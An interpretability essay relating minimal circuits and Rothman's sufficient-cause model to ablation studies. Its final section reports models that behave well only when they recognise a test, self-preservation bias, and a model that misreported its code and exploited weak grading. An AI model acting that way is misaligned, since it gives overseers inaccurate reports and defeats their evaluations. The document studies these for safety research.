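v₁ = x₂, v₂ = x₁, v₃ = x₁, v₄ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0

The symbol ⊕ is exclusive-or. The network combines all six values in the same way, giving 1 if an odd number of them are 1. Duplicates cancel, so the output always equals x₂. A circuit is faithful if it gives x₂ for every input:

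| Grade | Requirement for a faithful circuit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | At least one part is impossible to drop | All six parts |
| Locally minimal | No single part can go | {v₁, v₂, v₃} |
| Subset-minimal | No combination of parts can go | {v₂, v₄} |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer parts | {v₁} |

In the locally minimal circuit, v₂ and v₃ both equal x₁ and cancel each other. Removing either one leaves an uncancelled x₁, and removing v₁ leaves only 0, so no single part can be removed without making the output wrong. But removing v₂ and v₃ together leaves v₁, which gives the right output by itself.

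Local and subset minimality coincide if adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful. If a researcher can remove two parts from such a circuit and keep it faithful, then putting one back also keeps it faithful, so the researcher could have removed the other alone. Under this condition, one greedy pass is enough to find a subset-minimal circuit.

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a way to guarantee this property. It requires the circuit's output to stay close to the model's across a continuous range of inputs and for every combination of values that the other parts could take over that range. Adding one of those parts to the circuit therefore cannot break it.

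Such guarantees take a long time to compute, even for small networks. One experiment on handwritten digits considered only small changes to the input. Finding a circuit by testing sampled inputs took 0.3 seconds, but only 19% of these circuits were certain to stay faithful. Circuits with a proof took about ten minutes each and averaged 15.8 neurons, compared with 12.6 for the circuits found by sampling.

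### Searching 144 heads

The amount of work depends greatly on the grade of minimality. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham introduced quasi-minimality and a binary search for quasi-minimal circuits. If the 144 heads of GPT-2 small are added one at a time to an empty circuit, in a fixed order, the circuit starts out unfaithful and ends up faithful, so at some point adding a single head makes it faithful. Repeatedly halving the range finds such a point in at most eight tests.

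One greedy pass takes 144 tests. Repeating the pass until no single head can be removed takes at most 10,440 tests and gives a locally minimal circuit.

Proving that a circuit is the smallest possible can take far more tests, even if adding heads never does harm. Suppose that any four heads are enough and no two are. Testing larger or smaller sets can't show whether some set of three is enough, so a researcher has to test the sets of three. The result for one of these sets doesn't predict the result for another, so each needs its own test. Ruling out every set of three takes 487,344 tests, compared with 10,296 for every pair.

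Finding the smallest sufficient set of heads can be hard even when we know how the network is wired. Suppose that each neuron in a second layer switches on if at least one head in its own group is active, and that the output needs all of these neurons. The smallest sufficient set is then the smallest set with a member in every group. Finding it is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in time polynomial in the number of heads.

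Particular cases can still be manageable. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* searches for the smallest circuit using hitting sets, which are sets that share at least one part with every cut set. If adding parts to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, a circuit is faithful exactly when it is a hitting set. The method first finds small cut sets, then computes the smallest set that shares a part with each of them.

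In the running example, the cut sets with two parts are {A, D} and {A, E}. Part A belongs to both, so they imply only that a faithful circuit needs at least one part. Adding the cut sets {B, C, D} and {B, C, E} raises the minimum to two. The circuit {A, B} has two parts, so it is a smallest circuit. {A, C} and {D, E} are also smallest circuits, so even the strictest grade of minimality doesn't make a circuit unique.

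### Learning the whole family

In *Minimal Witness Reinforcement Learning*, Tsui, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a search program to find all the minimal sufficient sets of parts instead of one. The program proposes sets, and an automatic test accepts or rejects each one. They cite Rothman's 1976 paper, and in his terms this amounts to listing every causal pie.

Rewarding each accepted set individually does not work. If every accepted set gets the same reward, the program is not rewarded for leaving out idle parts. If smaller sets get a larger reward, it tends to find only the smallest.

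Tsui and colleagues instead compare the proposals in a batch. If adding parts never does harm, an accepted set shows that every larger set containing it is sufficient too. Each proposal earns credit for the sets that it alone shows to be sufficient. Suppose that a batch for the running example contains {A, B}, {A, B, C} and {D, E}, and that every set counts equally:

| Proposal | Sets that contain it | Sets that it alone shows to be sufficient |
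|---|---|---|
| {A, B} | 8 | 3 |
| {A, B, C} | 4 | 0 |
| {D, E} | 8 | 6 |

The padded set {A, B, C} adds no value because {A, B} already covers everything it covers. The separate alternative {D, E} adds the most. In practice, Tsui and colleagues weight the sets so that removing an unnecessary part from a proposed set increases its value by the same factor, whatever the set's size.

The method's first test used logical formulas with 16 to 19 known minimal sets each. The method found 67% of these sets, while the best standard method found 24%.

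They then searched for circuits among the 476 attention heads and MLP blocks of Qwen3-1.7B, using multiple-choice questions from ten subjects. To test a proposed circuit, they replaced the activations of every component outside it with those from another question. They accepted the circuit if this changed the model's next-token probabilities, measured by KL divergence, less than 20% as much as replacing the activations of all components. The method found an average of 8.9 circuits per subject, whereas ACDC returned one.

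For one subject, the method found 14 circuits, which used 189 heads and MLP blocks in total. Only seven of these components belonged to all 14 circuits. They are candidates for necessary causes because removing any one of them would disable every circuit found, but the search might have missed a circuit that doesn't use them.

Some circuits in these families may be locally minimal but still contain a pair of parts that could be removed together. Tsui and colleagues checked only that no single part could be removed, and adding parts sometimes made a circuit in Qwen fail. The circuits also did much worse on new questions, where replacing everything outside them changed the probabilities about 62% as much as replacing everything, far above the 20% limit. Many of the alternatives may therefore be sufficient only for the questions used to find them.

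### Requiring every larger set to work

In the exclusive-or network, {v₁} is faithful but {v₁, v₂} is not. So {v₁} is not a sufficient cause in Rothman's sense, because a sufficient cause has to produce the outcome whatever else is present.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* splits a model's weights into pieces and imposes a similar requirement on them. For each input, every set that contains all the important pieces must reproduce the model's output, so if two pieces cancel each other out, the method must count both as important.

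This solves the cancellation problem, but it does not guarantee a complete list of sufficient causes. In the running example, every set that contains {A, B} or {D, E} produces "Rome", so either pair could serve as the important pieces. The method is also designed to count as few pieces as important as possible, so it can leave one pair out.

The researchers applied the method to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 active pieces, of which 205 on average were important at each token. The requirement held only approximately. When an optimiser searched for the most damaging ablations of the unimportant pieces, the KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 after 20 steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. Some sets that add other pieces to the important ones therefore fail badly. The researchers suggest that complete robustness to such a search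 may not be desirable.

### Consistency and specificity

Even a sufficient set of components may reveal little about a particular behaviour, because other behaviours may depend on the same components. A light needs power as well as a switch, but every other appliance in the house needs power too. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore ask whether a circuit recurs across examples of a task and whether it matters more for that task than for others.

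They studied six tasks, including addition, indirect object identification and science questions, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they used gradients to rank the model's parts and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit consisted of the parts that appeared in at least half of these sets. They did this once with attention heads and whole MLP blocks as the parts, and once with individual MLP neurons.

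To measure specificity, they compared the loss of accuracy on a task after ablating its own circuit with the average loss after ablating the circuits of the other five:

| Parts | Typical share of an example's parts that belong to the task's circuit | Extra loss from ablating the task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | 89% | 0.7 percentage points |
| Neurons | 4% | 29.4 percentage points |

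These figures come from one way of ranking parts. A second way gave the same contrast, with 78% and 5.4 points for heads and MLP blocks, and 4.5% and 26.8 points for neurons.

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks are consistent but hardly specific. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 parts belonged to the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were whole MLP blocks. These parts may be needed for almost everything the model does, like a power supply. When two tasks were compared, the parts in only one task's circuit were not very specific to that task either. The exception was addition, where ablating these parts removed 95% of accuracy on that task and 25% on the others.

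The low consistency of neuron circuits might mean that different examples complete different sufficient causes, just as the same disease can have different sufficient causes in different patients. But Li and Subramani kept a fixed share of the neurons for each example without checking that this set was sufficient or that every neuron in it was needed. Some of the variation could come from neurons near the cut-off or from errors in the ranking.

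The circuit also depended heavily on the ranking method. On a scale from 0 (no shared parts) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits of heads and MLP blocks for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23. The first method's circuits for different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so changing the method altered the circuit more than changing the task did.

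## Where does the sufficient-cause model fit networks badly, and do other theories do better?

Rothman built the sufficient-cause model around events that either happen or don't, such as an infection. The parts of a network always output some number, and many of them make its answer less likely. The model fits networks badly in these respects, though each problem has at least a partial solution. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists have developed rival theories of causation, some of which make it clearer which experiment would reveal a backup.

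### The list depends on a cut-off

In an earlier example, three parts each add 2 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris", and the rest of the network contributes −3. The logit difference is therefore −3, −1, 1 or 3, depending on how many of the three are active. The sufficient causes change with the logit difference that a researcher requires before counting the behaviour as present:

| Logit difference must exceed | Sufficient causes |
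|---|---|
| −2 | Each part alone |
| 0 | Each of the three pairs |
| 2 | All three parts together |

With a cut-off of −2, any part can replace the others, but raising the cut-off to 2 makes every part a necessary cause without changing anything inside the network.

Watson and colleagues accept that explaining a continuous outcome means splitting its range at a cut-off. They argue that the cut-off comes from the question, because people who ask for an explanation already have a contrast in mind. For example, a loan applicant wants to know why her credit score is below 700, rather than why it has its exact value. This works well when the question is why a model preferred "Rome" to "Paris", because the preference switches where the difference between their logits is zero. It works less well for measures like KL divergence, which have no natural cut-off.

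A researcher can at least report how far the cut-off can move before the list changes. In the example, the three pairs remain the sufficient causes for any cut-off from −1 up to 1, but a small rise in the cut-off changes the list for the neurons that favour vowels after "an".

### "Absent" has no fixed meaning

A patient can be free of the tuberculosis bacterium, but an attention head always outputs something. Calling a head absent means that a researcher has replaced its output, so the list of sufficient causes depends on what the researcher replaced it with.

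In the earlier Louvre example, zeroing any one of three parts left the answer "Paris" unchanged, but zeroing any two changed it, so there are three sufficient causes, each a pair of parts. Patching in any one part from the Colosseum prompt changed the answer to "Rome", so under that replacement the only sufficient cause contains all three parts.

Epidemiologists have a version of this problem. Höfler notes that a trial comparing a drug with a placebo estimates a different effect from one comparing it with an established drug. He also asks how long a lifelong smoker who died of lung cancer at 54 would have lived without the cancer. Never smoking would also have lowered the man's risk of heart disease, whereas successful chemotherapy would not have. Höfler concludes that researchers should evaluate the action that removes a condition, because "removing the condition" is too vague to have a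 single effect.

In *Causal Explanations for Image Classifiers*, Chockler, Kelly and colleagues (2026) include the replacement value in their definitions. Each pixel has a variable that equals 1 if the pixel keeps its original value and 0 if a chosen masking value replaces it. An explanation is a minimal set of original pixels that preserves the classification while the rest are masked. Their program finds sufficient sets that are close to minimal and average 3% to 5% of the image.

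The same step makes a list of sufficient causes for a network well defined, provided that everyone states the replacement value. But Chockler and colleagues rely on pixels being independent, since covering one pixel does not alter another. Removing an attention head often alters later heads, so a researcher also has to state whether later parts of the network may change as a result.

### Some parts work against the answer

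Suppose that heads P and Q each add 2 to the score for "Rome", an opposing head O subtracts 3, and the model answers "Rome" if the total is above zero. The sufficient causes are:

answer "Rome" = (P and Q) or (P and not O) or (Q and not O)

With all three heads active, the total is 1 and only the first sufficient cause is complete. Removing P lowers the total to −1, and the answer disappears. Removing O as well raises it to 2, and the answer returns. The removal rule does not cover such cases.

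In the sufficient-cause model, a factor's absence can be a component cause. *Truncation by death in the sufficient-cause framework* lists nine types of sufficient cause for two factors, since each factor may need to be present, need to be absent, or not matter. Pearce and Greenland (2022), in *On the evolution of concepts*, recount how Greenland and Poole mapped all 16 ways a person can respond to two exposures onto nine such types.

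Allowing a sufficient cause to require the absence of some heads makes the search much larger. Ten heads give 1,024 sets if only presence counts, but 59,049 combinations if each head can be required, excluded or ignored.

Counting absences as causes also risks making almost everything a cause. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) discusses an example from the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock, in which an assassin decides not to poison a victim's coffee and a bodyguard adds an antidote anyway. The antidote and the absence of poison were each sufficient for the victim to survive, so the model counts both as causes, though most people would deny that the antidote was one. A network likewise has many inactive parts that would spoil an answer if they became active, and strictly speaking the inactivity of each is a component cause of that answer. Halpern's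 remedy is to give less weight to abnormal alternatives. A simpler remedy for networks, based on Mackie's causal field, is to leave out any part that stays inactive on every prompt under study.

### Which cause did the work?

A causal pie shows which factors together are enough to cause a disease, but not when each one arrived. *Sufficient component cause simulations*, a paper on teaching epidemiology, gives the usual remedy, which is to attribute the disease to the first sufficient cause completed, even if the patient completes others later. For a single exposure, the counterfactual model has four types of people and the plain sufficient-cause model has eight. Suzuki shows that taking account of when each sufficient cause would be completed raises the number to 24.

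Attributing an outcome entirely to the first sufficient cause works for a disease because a disease begins only once. In a transformer, the outputs of a head in layer 9 and a head in layer 10 both go into the final sum. If both heads support "Rome", we shouldn't attribute the answer entirely to the layer 9 head just because it wrote first. Their order matters less than whether the layer 10 head would have behaved differently without the layer 9 head.

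As the two rock-throwing cases showed, ablation results alone cannot settle that question. Let M be a main head and K a second head, and compare two formulas:

answer = M or K

answer = M or (K and not M)

The first formula describes overdetermination and the second preemption, and both fit the results of every combination of removals. Rothman requires a sufficient cause to be minimal, which even favours the first formula, because K's presence guarantees the answer whatever happens to M. So a list of sufficient causes compiled from ablations will describe overdetermination when the network works by preemption.

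This is one instance of a wider problem. VanderWeele and Richardson point out that two sufficient-cause models can imply exactly the same outcomes although two factors share a sufficient cause in one model and never do in the other. The ambiguity can remain even if every set is minimal. Suppose a behaviour occurs unless A, B and C are all active or all inactive. Either of these formulas fits:

(A and not B) or (B and not C) or (C and not A)

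(B and not A) or (C and not B) or (A and not C)

Each of the six pairs is a minimal sufficient cause, but three of them are enough to account for every outcome, and we can't tell from the outcomes which three correspond to real mechanisms. If no part works against the behaviour, this particular ambiguity disappears, because each minimal sufficient cause is then the only explanation of at least one outcome.

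Höfler concludes that the sufficient-cause model matters more for concepts than for inference, because several mechanisms often fit the same counterfactual effect in the same person. This limit is less severe for networks, where researchers can inspect the intermediate steps. In *Marginal Sufficient Component Cause Model*, Suzuki and Yamamoto similarly write that we cannot discern differences in when sufficient causes are completed until we consider the hidden mechanistic paths.

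Suzuki describes an extension that does this by drawing one set of pies for an intermediate event and another for the outcome. The extension distinguishes a pathway that is present in a person from one that operates. In a network with a dormant backup, the intermediate event would be the backup writing the answer. The pathway through the backup is always present, but it operates only after someone removes the main head.

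### Lewis, Wright, Halpern and Pearl, and Beckers

Two small models are enough to compare the other theories. In the first, two redundant heads P and Q are both active:

answer = P or Q

In the second, W stands for the backup's writing the answer. In the intact network, M and K are both present and W is off:

W = K and not M

answer = M or W

The philosopher David Lewis analysed causation through counterfactual dependence. As Mueller summarises the theory, an event E depends on C if E would have occurred had C occurred, and would not have occurred otherwise. The answer doesn't depend on P or Q, because each would compensate for the loss of the other, or on M, because K would replace it. Researchers measure this kind of dependence when they ablate one part at a time.

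Lewis counted C as a cause of E if a chain of dependences links them, even if E does not itself depend on C. By this rule, the main head, M, is a cause. Its direct contribution to the logits depends on M, and the answer depends on that contribution. If a researcher removed only the contribution and let later heads read M's output as usual, the backup would stay dormant and the answer would disappear. The rule does not make P or Q a cause, since removing P's direct contribution still leaves Q's.

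Mueller gives a practical reason to look for chains. An earlier study of Pythia-70M had found a feature (a learned direction in the model's activations) in layer 3 that helps continue numbered lists, but the study's circuit showed nothing feeding into that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the outcome and found detectors of particular numbers, which fed detectors of number sequences, which fed detectors of increasing sequences. The original search had missed them because it kept only features with a measurable effect on the final output.

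But chains can also lead to absurd verdicts. Mueller repeats another of Hall's examples, in which a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks because of it and survives because of ducking. This chain makes the boulder count as a cause of the hiker's survival. Similarly, ablating M makes the backup write the answer, and the answer now depends on the backup, so the ablation counts as a cause of the answer it was meant to remove.

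The legal scholar Richard Wright proposed the NESS (Necessary Element of a Sufficient Set) test as a better way to judge liability than asking whether harm would have occurred "but for" the defendant's act. Under this test, a cause is "necessary for the sufficiency of a set of existing antecedent conditions" (quoted in Beckers 2020, *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*). P passes because {P} is enough for the answer and the empty set isn't. Q passes for the same reason, and M passes too. The dormant backup fails because W is off and so cannot belong to a set of conditions that actually held.

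NESS is close to Mackie's INUS condition, but Wright requires sufficiency to follow the direction of causal laws, from earlier conditions to later ones. Beckers argues that each structural equation, which gives a variable's value in terms of its causes, can serve as such a law. A set of values is directly sufficient for an outcome if the equation gives that outcome whatever values the other variables take. Wright also allows chains of causes, so his theory has the same difficulty as Lewis's with the ablation that "causes" the answer.

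Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl kept dependence but allowed it to be tested under a contingency, with some other variables held fixed. Their first two definitions allow those variables to be set to values they did not actually have. If Q is switched off, the answer depends on P, so P is a cause, and so is Q by the same argument.

Halpern's modified definition allows other variables to be held only at their actual values. A set of parts X is a cause if:

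- X and the outcome both actually occurred
- changing X, while holding some set of other variables at their actual values, removes the outcome
- no smaller part of X meets these conditions

P alone fails the test because Q is actually on, and holding Q on preserves the answer. P and Q together form a cause, and each is part of that cause. M passes alone because removing it while W is held at its actual value, off, removes the answer. Gong and colleagues applied nearly the same test to GPT-2 small when they removed the name movers and froze the backups, though the result was a smaller logit difference rather than a lost answer.

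The philosopher Sander Beckers adds a counterfactual condition to NESS and calls the result CNESS. C causes E if C is a NESS cause of E along some path, and some alternative to C would not have been a NESS cause of E along that path or any part of it. The main head, M, counts as a cause because it produces the answer directly, while in its absence the answer would come through W, which is a different route. When M is ablated, the answer does come through W, but the intact head would have produced it by the direct route, which Beckers counts as part of every path. The ablation therefore fails the test, and CNESS avoids the absurd verdict that the ablation caused the answer.

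The table assumes that the researcher records whether the backup writes the answer:

| Theory | What makes a part a cause | Each of two redundant heads | Main head with a dormant backup | The dormant backup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient causes | It belongs to a completed sufficient cause | Yes | Yes | No |
| Lewis, dependence | Without it, no answer | No | No | No |
| Lewis, chains | A chain of dependences links it to the answer | No | Yes, through its direct contribution | No |
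| Wright, NESS | A set that actually held needs it to be sufficient | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halpern and Pearl, first two versions | The answer depends on it under an allowed contingency | Yes | Yes | No |
| Halpern, modified | The answer depends on it with others held at actual values | Only as part of a joint cause | Yes | No |
| Beckers, CNESS | It is a NESS cause, and an alternative to it would not work by the same route | Yes | Yes | No |

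If the researcher records only whether M and K are intact, every theory in the table treats them as a pair of redundant heads. Halpern finds the same with Suzy and Billy, where a model with variables only for the two throws cannot show whose rock broke the bottle. Adding variables for which rock hit the bottle solves the problem.

Adding variables to a causal model can also change what counts as a cause, even when the behaviour being explained stays the same. In another of Halpern's examples, lightning and an arsonist's match are each enough to burn down a forest, so under the modified definition they are a joint cause. If the causal model distinguishes fires started by lightning alone, by the match alone and by both, each is a cause separately. If it singles out only fires started by the match alone, the lightning is a cause and the match isn't even part of one. Halpern defends this by arguing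 that the choice of variables expresses what the investigator wants explained. Two researchers who divide a network into different parts can therefore disagree about causes while agreeing about the result of every experiment.

### Cut sets or pies?

The modified definition and NESS identify different groups of parts. In the running example, the model answers "Rome" if (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E). With all five parts active, the causes under the modified definition are the four cut sets, such as {A, D}. Under NESS, a part counts if it is needed in a set that is enough for the answer, so the groups are the three sufficient causes, such as {A, B}. Both definitions include all five parts, but a researcher needs the cut sets to disable the behaviour and the sufficient causes to understand how the network produces it.

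The sufficient-cause model also handles one kind of case better than the first Halpern–Pearl definition. Suppose that A, D and E are active but B and C aren't, so only {D, E} is complete. The first definition counts A as a cause, because A would matter if B were on and D were off. In an equivalent case that Halpern describes, an accomplice loads a gun for someone who never fires it, and another person shoots the prisoner dead. Hopkins and Pearl used this case to show that the first definition wrongly counts loading the gun as a cause of death. The two later definitions correct the mistake.

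*Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) combines six definitions of sufficiency with two of necessity to give twelve definitions of causation. One of these is equivalent to Halpern's modified definition, but none is equivalent to the earlier Halpern–Pearl versions. Beckers thinks this is a better argument for the modified definition than its success with examples, because Pearl had originally promised to capture the idea of a necessary element of a sufficient set. He still prefers another of the twelve, which requires sufficiency along a particular causal network.

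Halpern says that he knows no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one, and that the most one can hope to show is that it is useful. His modified definition is probably the most useful of these theories for ablation studies, because it translates directly into an experiment in which the researcher removes the suspected cause and freezes whatever might respond to the removal.

### Does the model only relabel structural equations?

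A structural causal model consists of variables and an equation for each one. The formula for "Rome" in the running example is already such an equation, and Beckers reads "E = A or B" as two causal laws, one for each way of producing E. Drawing each way as a pie adds nothing to the equation. The pies also leave out the equation for the backup, which distinguishes preemption from overdetermination. A sceptic could therefore say that structural models contain everything in the sufficient-cause model and more.

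Epidemiologists have had a similar argument. In *Author's response to Poole, C. Commentary*, Gatto, Campbell and Schwartz (2010) quote Poole as questioning whether redundant causation needed explaining "in terms any deeper than those of potential outcomes". They reply that his criticism raises larger issues about the place of simplified examples, and of the sufficient-cause model, in methods research. Wensink and colleagues, who recommend causal pies to biologists, concede that the model does not in itself give different results from more specific models. They value it because it helps readers quickly grasp the structure that different problems share.

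There is some evidence that sufficient causes add information to causal diagrams, whose arrows normally show only what affects what. *Directed Acyclic Graphs, Sufficient Causes, and the Properties of Conditioning* (VanderWeele and Robins, 2007) shows that adding them reveals cases where two causes are statistically independent among people with the same outcome, which the ordinary diagram does not show.

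To see how this could apply to heads, suppose that A and B are each active on half of the prompts, independently. An ordinary diagram has an arrow from each to the answer. Now take only the prompts on which the answer fails to appear:

| Sufficient causes (each U is present half the time, independently) | A active, among all failures | A active, among failures with B active |
|---|---|---|
| (A and U₁) or (B and U₂) | 33% | 33% |
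| (A and B and U) | 43% | 33% |

Knowing that B was active makes A less likely to have been active if the two share a sufficient cause, but doesn't change A's probability if they belong to separate ones. A researcher could look for this pattern in recordings without ablating anything. The test would be hard to apply, though, because heads that respond to the same features of a prompt are unlikely to be independent to begin with.

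The charge of relabelling is therefore largely right about the logic, but it matters less for networks than for diseases. Nobody has the full equations for a disease such as tuberculosis, whereas researchers have all of a network's equations but far too many to understand. They lack a short description of which combinations of parts matter. A list of sufficient causes is such a description, as long as it also includes which parts respond to the loss of others.

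### Are counterfactual experiments enough?

Mueller concludes that counterfactual theories are enough for interpreting networks if researchers read them correctly. He rejects regularity theories because they come close to equating causation with correlation. He classes Mackie's account as an inferential theory. Such theories propose rules by which certain effects always follow certain causes, and he doubts that researchers could find satisfying evidence to distinguish these rules from strong correlations. He also considers Wesley Salmon's idea that a cause transfers a conserved quantity to its effect, but finds no obvious candidate for that quantity in a transformer.

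He mainly argues that many rivals to the counterfactual theory arose because counterfactuals are hard to observe in settings such as clinical trials, but they are easy to observe in a network. He therefore recommends more varied experiments instead of a new theory, and suggests testing methods on toy models built with known redundancy.

Mueller's doubt about Mackie applies to anyone who infers sufficiency from observation, but it is weaker when researchers establish sufficiency by intervening. Beckers proves that a set of values is sufficient, in his direct sense, exactly when the outcome holds under every intervention on the remaining variables. On that reading, sufficient causes summarise the results of many counterfactual experiments, and the experiments Mueller prefers are the way to find them.

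He develops the point about evidence further as a co-author of a later paper. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that interpretability researchers often make stronger causal claims than their experiments support. They use Pearl's ladder, which has three levels: association, intervention and counterfactuals about a particular case. Their example is a model's refusal of harmful requests:

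| Level | Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association | Activations in a layer predict refusal | Refusal can be decoded from the layer | The layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations changes the refusal rate | The change affects refusal under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or it will work on new attacks |
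| Counterfactual | On one prompt where the model complied, a certain change would have made it refuse | The claim about that run | The same change works on other prompts |

They say that circuit discovery typically provides second-level evidence for a third-level claim. Ablating a circuit shows what that ablation does on the tested prompts, but it doesn't show that the behaviour is located only in that circuit.

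They also argue that evidence supports a class of explanations that the experiments so far cannot distinguish, never a single explanation. Two iron filings, one of them magnetised, look and weigh the same, and it takes a magnet to tell them apart. Similarly, researchers cannot tell overdetermination from preemption until they record or freeze the backup.

Joshi and colleagues are perhaps too pessimistic about the third level, where they call claims about what a model would have done on the same prompt largely unverifiable without controlled supervision. If such a claim names an exact change to the activations, a researcher can test it by rerunning the prompt with that change. It is harder to say what the changed activations represent and to show that the result extends to other prompts.

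### A proposal to score INUS conditions

The interpretability framework Mechanistic Validity proposes scoring parts directly by Mackie's conditions. Its *A10 — Regularity / INUS Conditions* describes a program that would find every minimal sufficient set of parts for a behaviour, check that each part is needed within its set, and count how many sets each part belongs to. A part in every set would be a necessary cause, while a part in several but not all would be a true INUS condition. The framework reports no results because the program is still "a stub awaiting implementation".

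The framework's guide to reading the scores also needs correcting. It describes a part that belongs to only one sufficient set as fragile, with no backup for its role, although elsewhere it calls such parts "more replaceable". In the running example, D belongs to only one set, yet removing it has no effect. The framework also says that parts in many sets are "harder to kill" because alternative pathways exist. But a behaviour survives the removal of a part only through sets that do not contain that part. Removing A disables two of the three sets, which leaves the behaviour with less backup than removing D does. A more useful score would count the sufficient sets that survive a part's removal, which is one for A and two for B, C, D and E.

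## What follows for safety arguments that rest on finding a behaviour's cause?

AI developers use experiments on a model's internal parts as evidence about whether the model is safe to release. Some of these experiments are ablations. Others use steering, in which researchers add or subtract a direction in the residual stream to strengthen or weaken whatever it represents. People draw four kinds of conclusion from such evidence, and each depends on different facts about the behaviour's sufficient causes:

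| Argument | What it needs |
|---|---|
| "We removed X and the behaviour stayed, so X plays no part" | Nothing can rescue it, because the conclusion doesn't follow |
| "We removed X and the behaviour stopped, so the model is fixed" | X includes a part of every sufficient cause that deployment could complete |
| "We will see it coming by watching X" | X belongs to every sufficient cause |
| "It behaved well for the right reason" | The sufficient cause at work in testing is also at work in deployment |

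Suppose that the running example now describes something harmful:

harmful behaviour = (A and B) or (A and C) or (D and E)

Many of the real cases concern test awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass every test and still be dangerous.

### "We removed X and the behaviour stayed, so X plays no part"

Removing A doesn't change the behaviour while D and E are both active. An auditor who concludes from this that A doesn't matter will be wrong about every prompt on which D or E is inactive.

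*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) contains a null result of this kind. The experimenters checked whether test awareness was distorting their measure of how strongly models favour their own survival. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B, ablating a direction linked to test awareness hardly changed the score, but steering the model towards greater test awareness lowered it from 56.7% to 39.9%.

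Test awareness can therefore affect this score a great deal. The ablation probably did little because there was little awareness to remove. Words that signal awareness had a rate of only 0.8% before the steering and 5.2% after it. The paper draws a narrower conclusion from the null result, that recognising a test was not causing the model to hide self-preservation. The evidence supports that if the ablation removed any awareness the model had not put into words.

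A null result can be good news when developers want to keep the behaviour. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, a report on the model's testing, describes an evaluation about financial crimes in which the model never took a misaligned action, even when the experimenters suppressed directions linked to test awareness. Anthropic takes this as a sign that test awareness is not the only reason for the model's good conduct. In Rothman's terms, good conduct on these prompts had a sufficient cause that did not include whatever the experimenters suppressed. Test awareness could still matter on other prompts, and it apparently did in two other evaluations of the same model.

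### "We removed X and the behaviour stopped, so the model is fixed"

Suppose an auditor's test prompts activate only A and B. Removing B stops the harmful behaviour in every test. In deployment, the behaviour returns when a prompt activates A and C, or D and E. The fix also fails if removing B activates a backup component, as removing the name mover heads did in GPT-2 small.

Developers can make the same mistake when they use training, rather than ablation, to remove a behaviour. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tests of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on honeypots, which are tasks that offer a tempting way to cheat. The model almost never cheated in most of the environments, and it cheated in about 10% of attempts overall. The next best model, Claude Opus 5.5, cheated in about 30%. peralice briefly thought that Anthropic might have solved the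 problem of models gaming their tasks in straightforward ways.

A closer look at the transcripts showed that Fable 5.2 had misreported which numbers its own code used. It also cheated on a separate programming task that had exploitable flaws but wasn't designed as a honeypot. After a couple of days' work, the tentative conclusion was that Fable lies, overclaims and exploits weak grading about as much as Opus 5.5, and that the big improvement covers only one kind of exploit. Nobody has traced the internal causes, but we would expect this pattern if training had blocked some sufficient causes of cheating and left others intact.

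### Where a fact is and where to edit it

A related problem arose in work on editing facts in language models. Researchers had used denoising to find the layers that seemed to hold a fact, then edited those layers' weights to change it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether denoising results predicted which layer was best to edit. The results were not a useful guide for replacing an old fact with a new one, and edits could succeed in layers that denoising had not picked out.

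The threshold example suggests one reason. Suppose that layer 5 adds 3 to the logit difference between "Rome" and "Paris" and the other layers add nothing. Denoising would pick out layer 5. But an edit that makes layer 9 subtract 5 would also change the answer to "Paris", because it only has to outweigh layer 5's contribution. Layer 5 would still support "Rome", so the old answer could return on any prompt where the edited part of layer 9 is inactive.

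Later work suggests that successful edits are even weaker evidence of where a behaviour is located. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, searched for the best possible edit at each location and found that edits at random locations could work as well as retraining the whole model. Getting the desired behaviour by editing a part is therefore little evidence that the behaviour came from that part.

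*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) reports a more hopeful result. The researchers first worked out which parts of a model look up a fact, then edited those parts. These edits held up better than other edits when the researchers changed the format of the question or tried to train the old fact back in. The removal rule offers an explanation. If many ways of asking a question depend on the same lookup, changing the lookup disables sufficient causes that the editor never tested. Knowing where to edit seems to require knowing what a part does, which a large patching effect alone doesn't show.

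### Prevention without full knowledge

Rothman's model gives grounds for optimism here, because blocking one component of each sufficient cause is enough to prevent a disease. Doctors who keep the tuberculosis bacterium out of a patient stop all four pies in the earlier example from being completed, even though each contains factors that nobody has identified.

An auditor can likewise end the harmful behaviour by removing the cut set {A, D}, without learning that B, C and E exist. Blocking A alone is still worthwhile. A belongs to two of the three sufficient causes, so blocking it prevents the harm on every prompt where D and E are not both active.

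Experiments with planted behaviours suggest that models can have bottlenecks. *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models To Act Like They Are Deployed* describes a model trained to add type hints (labels for kinds of data) to its Python code during tests but not in deployment. Adding a single steering vector to the model's activations suppressed its test awareness and made it act during tests as if it were deployed.

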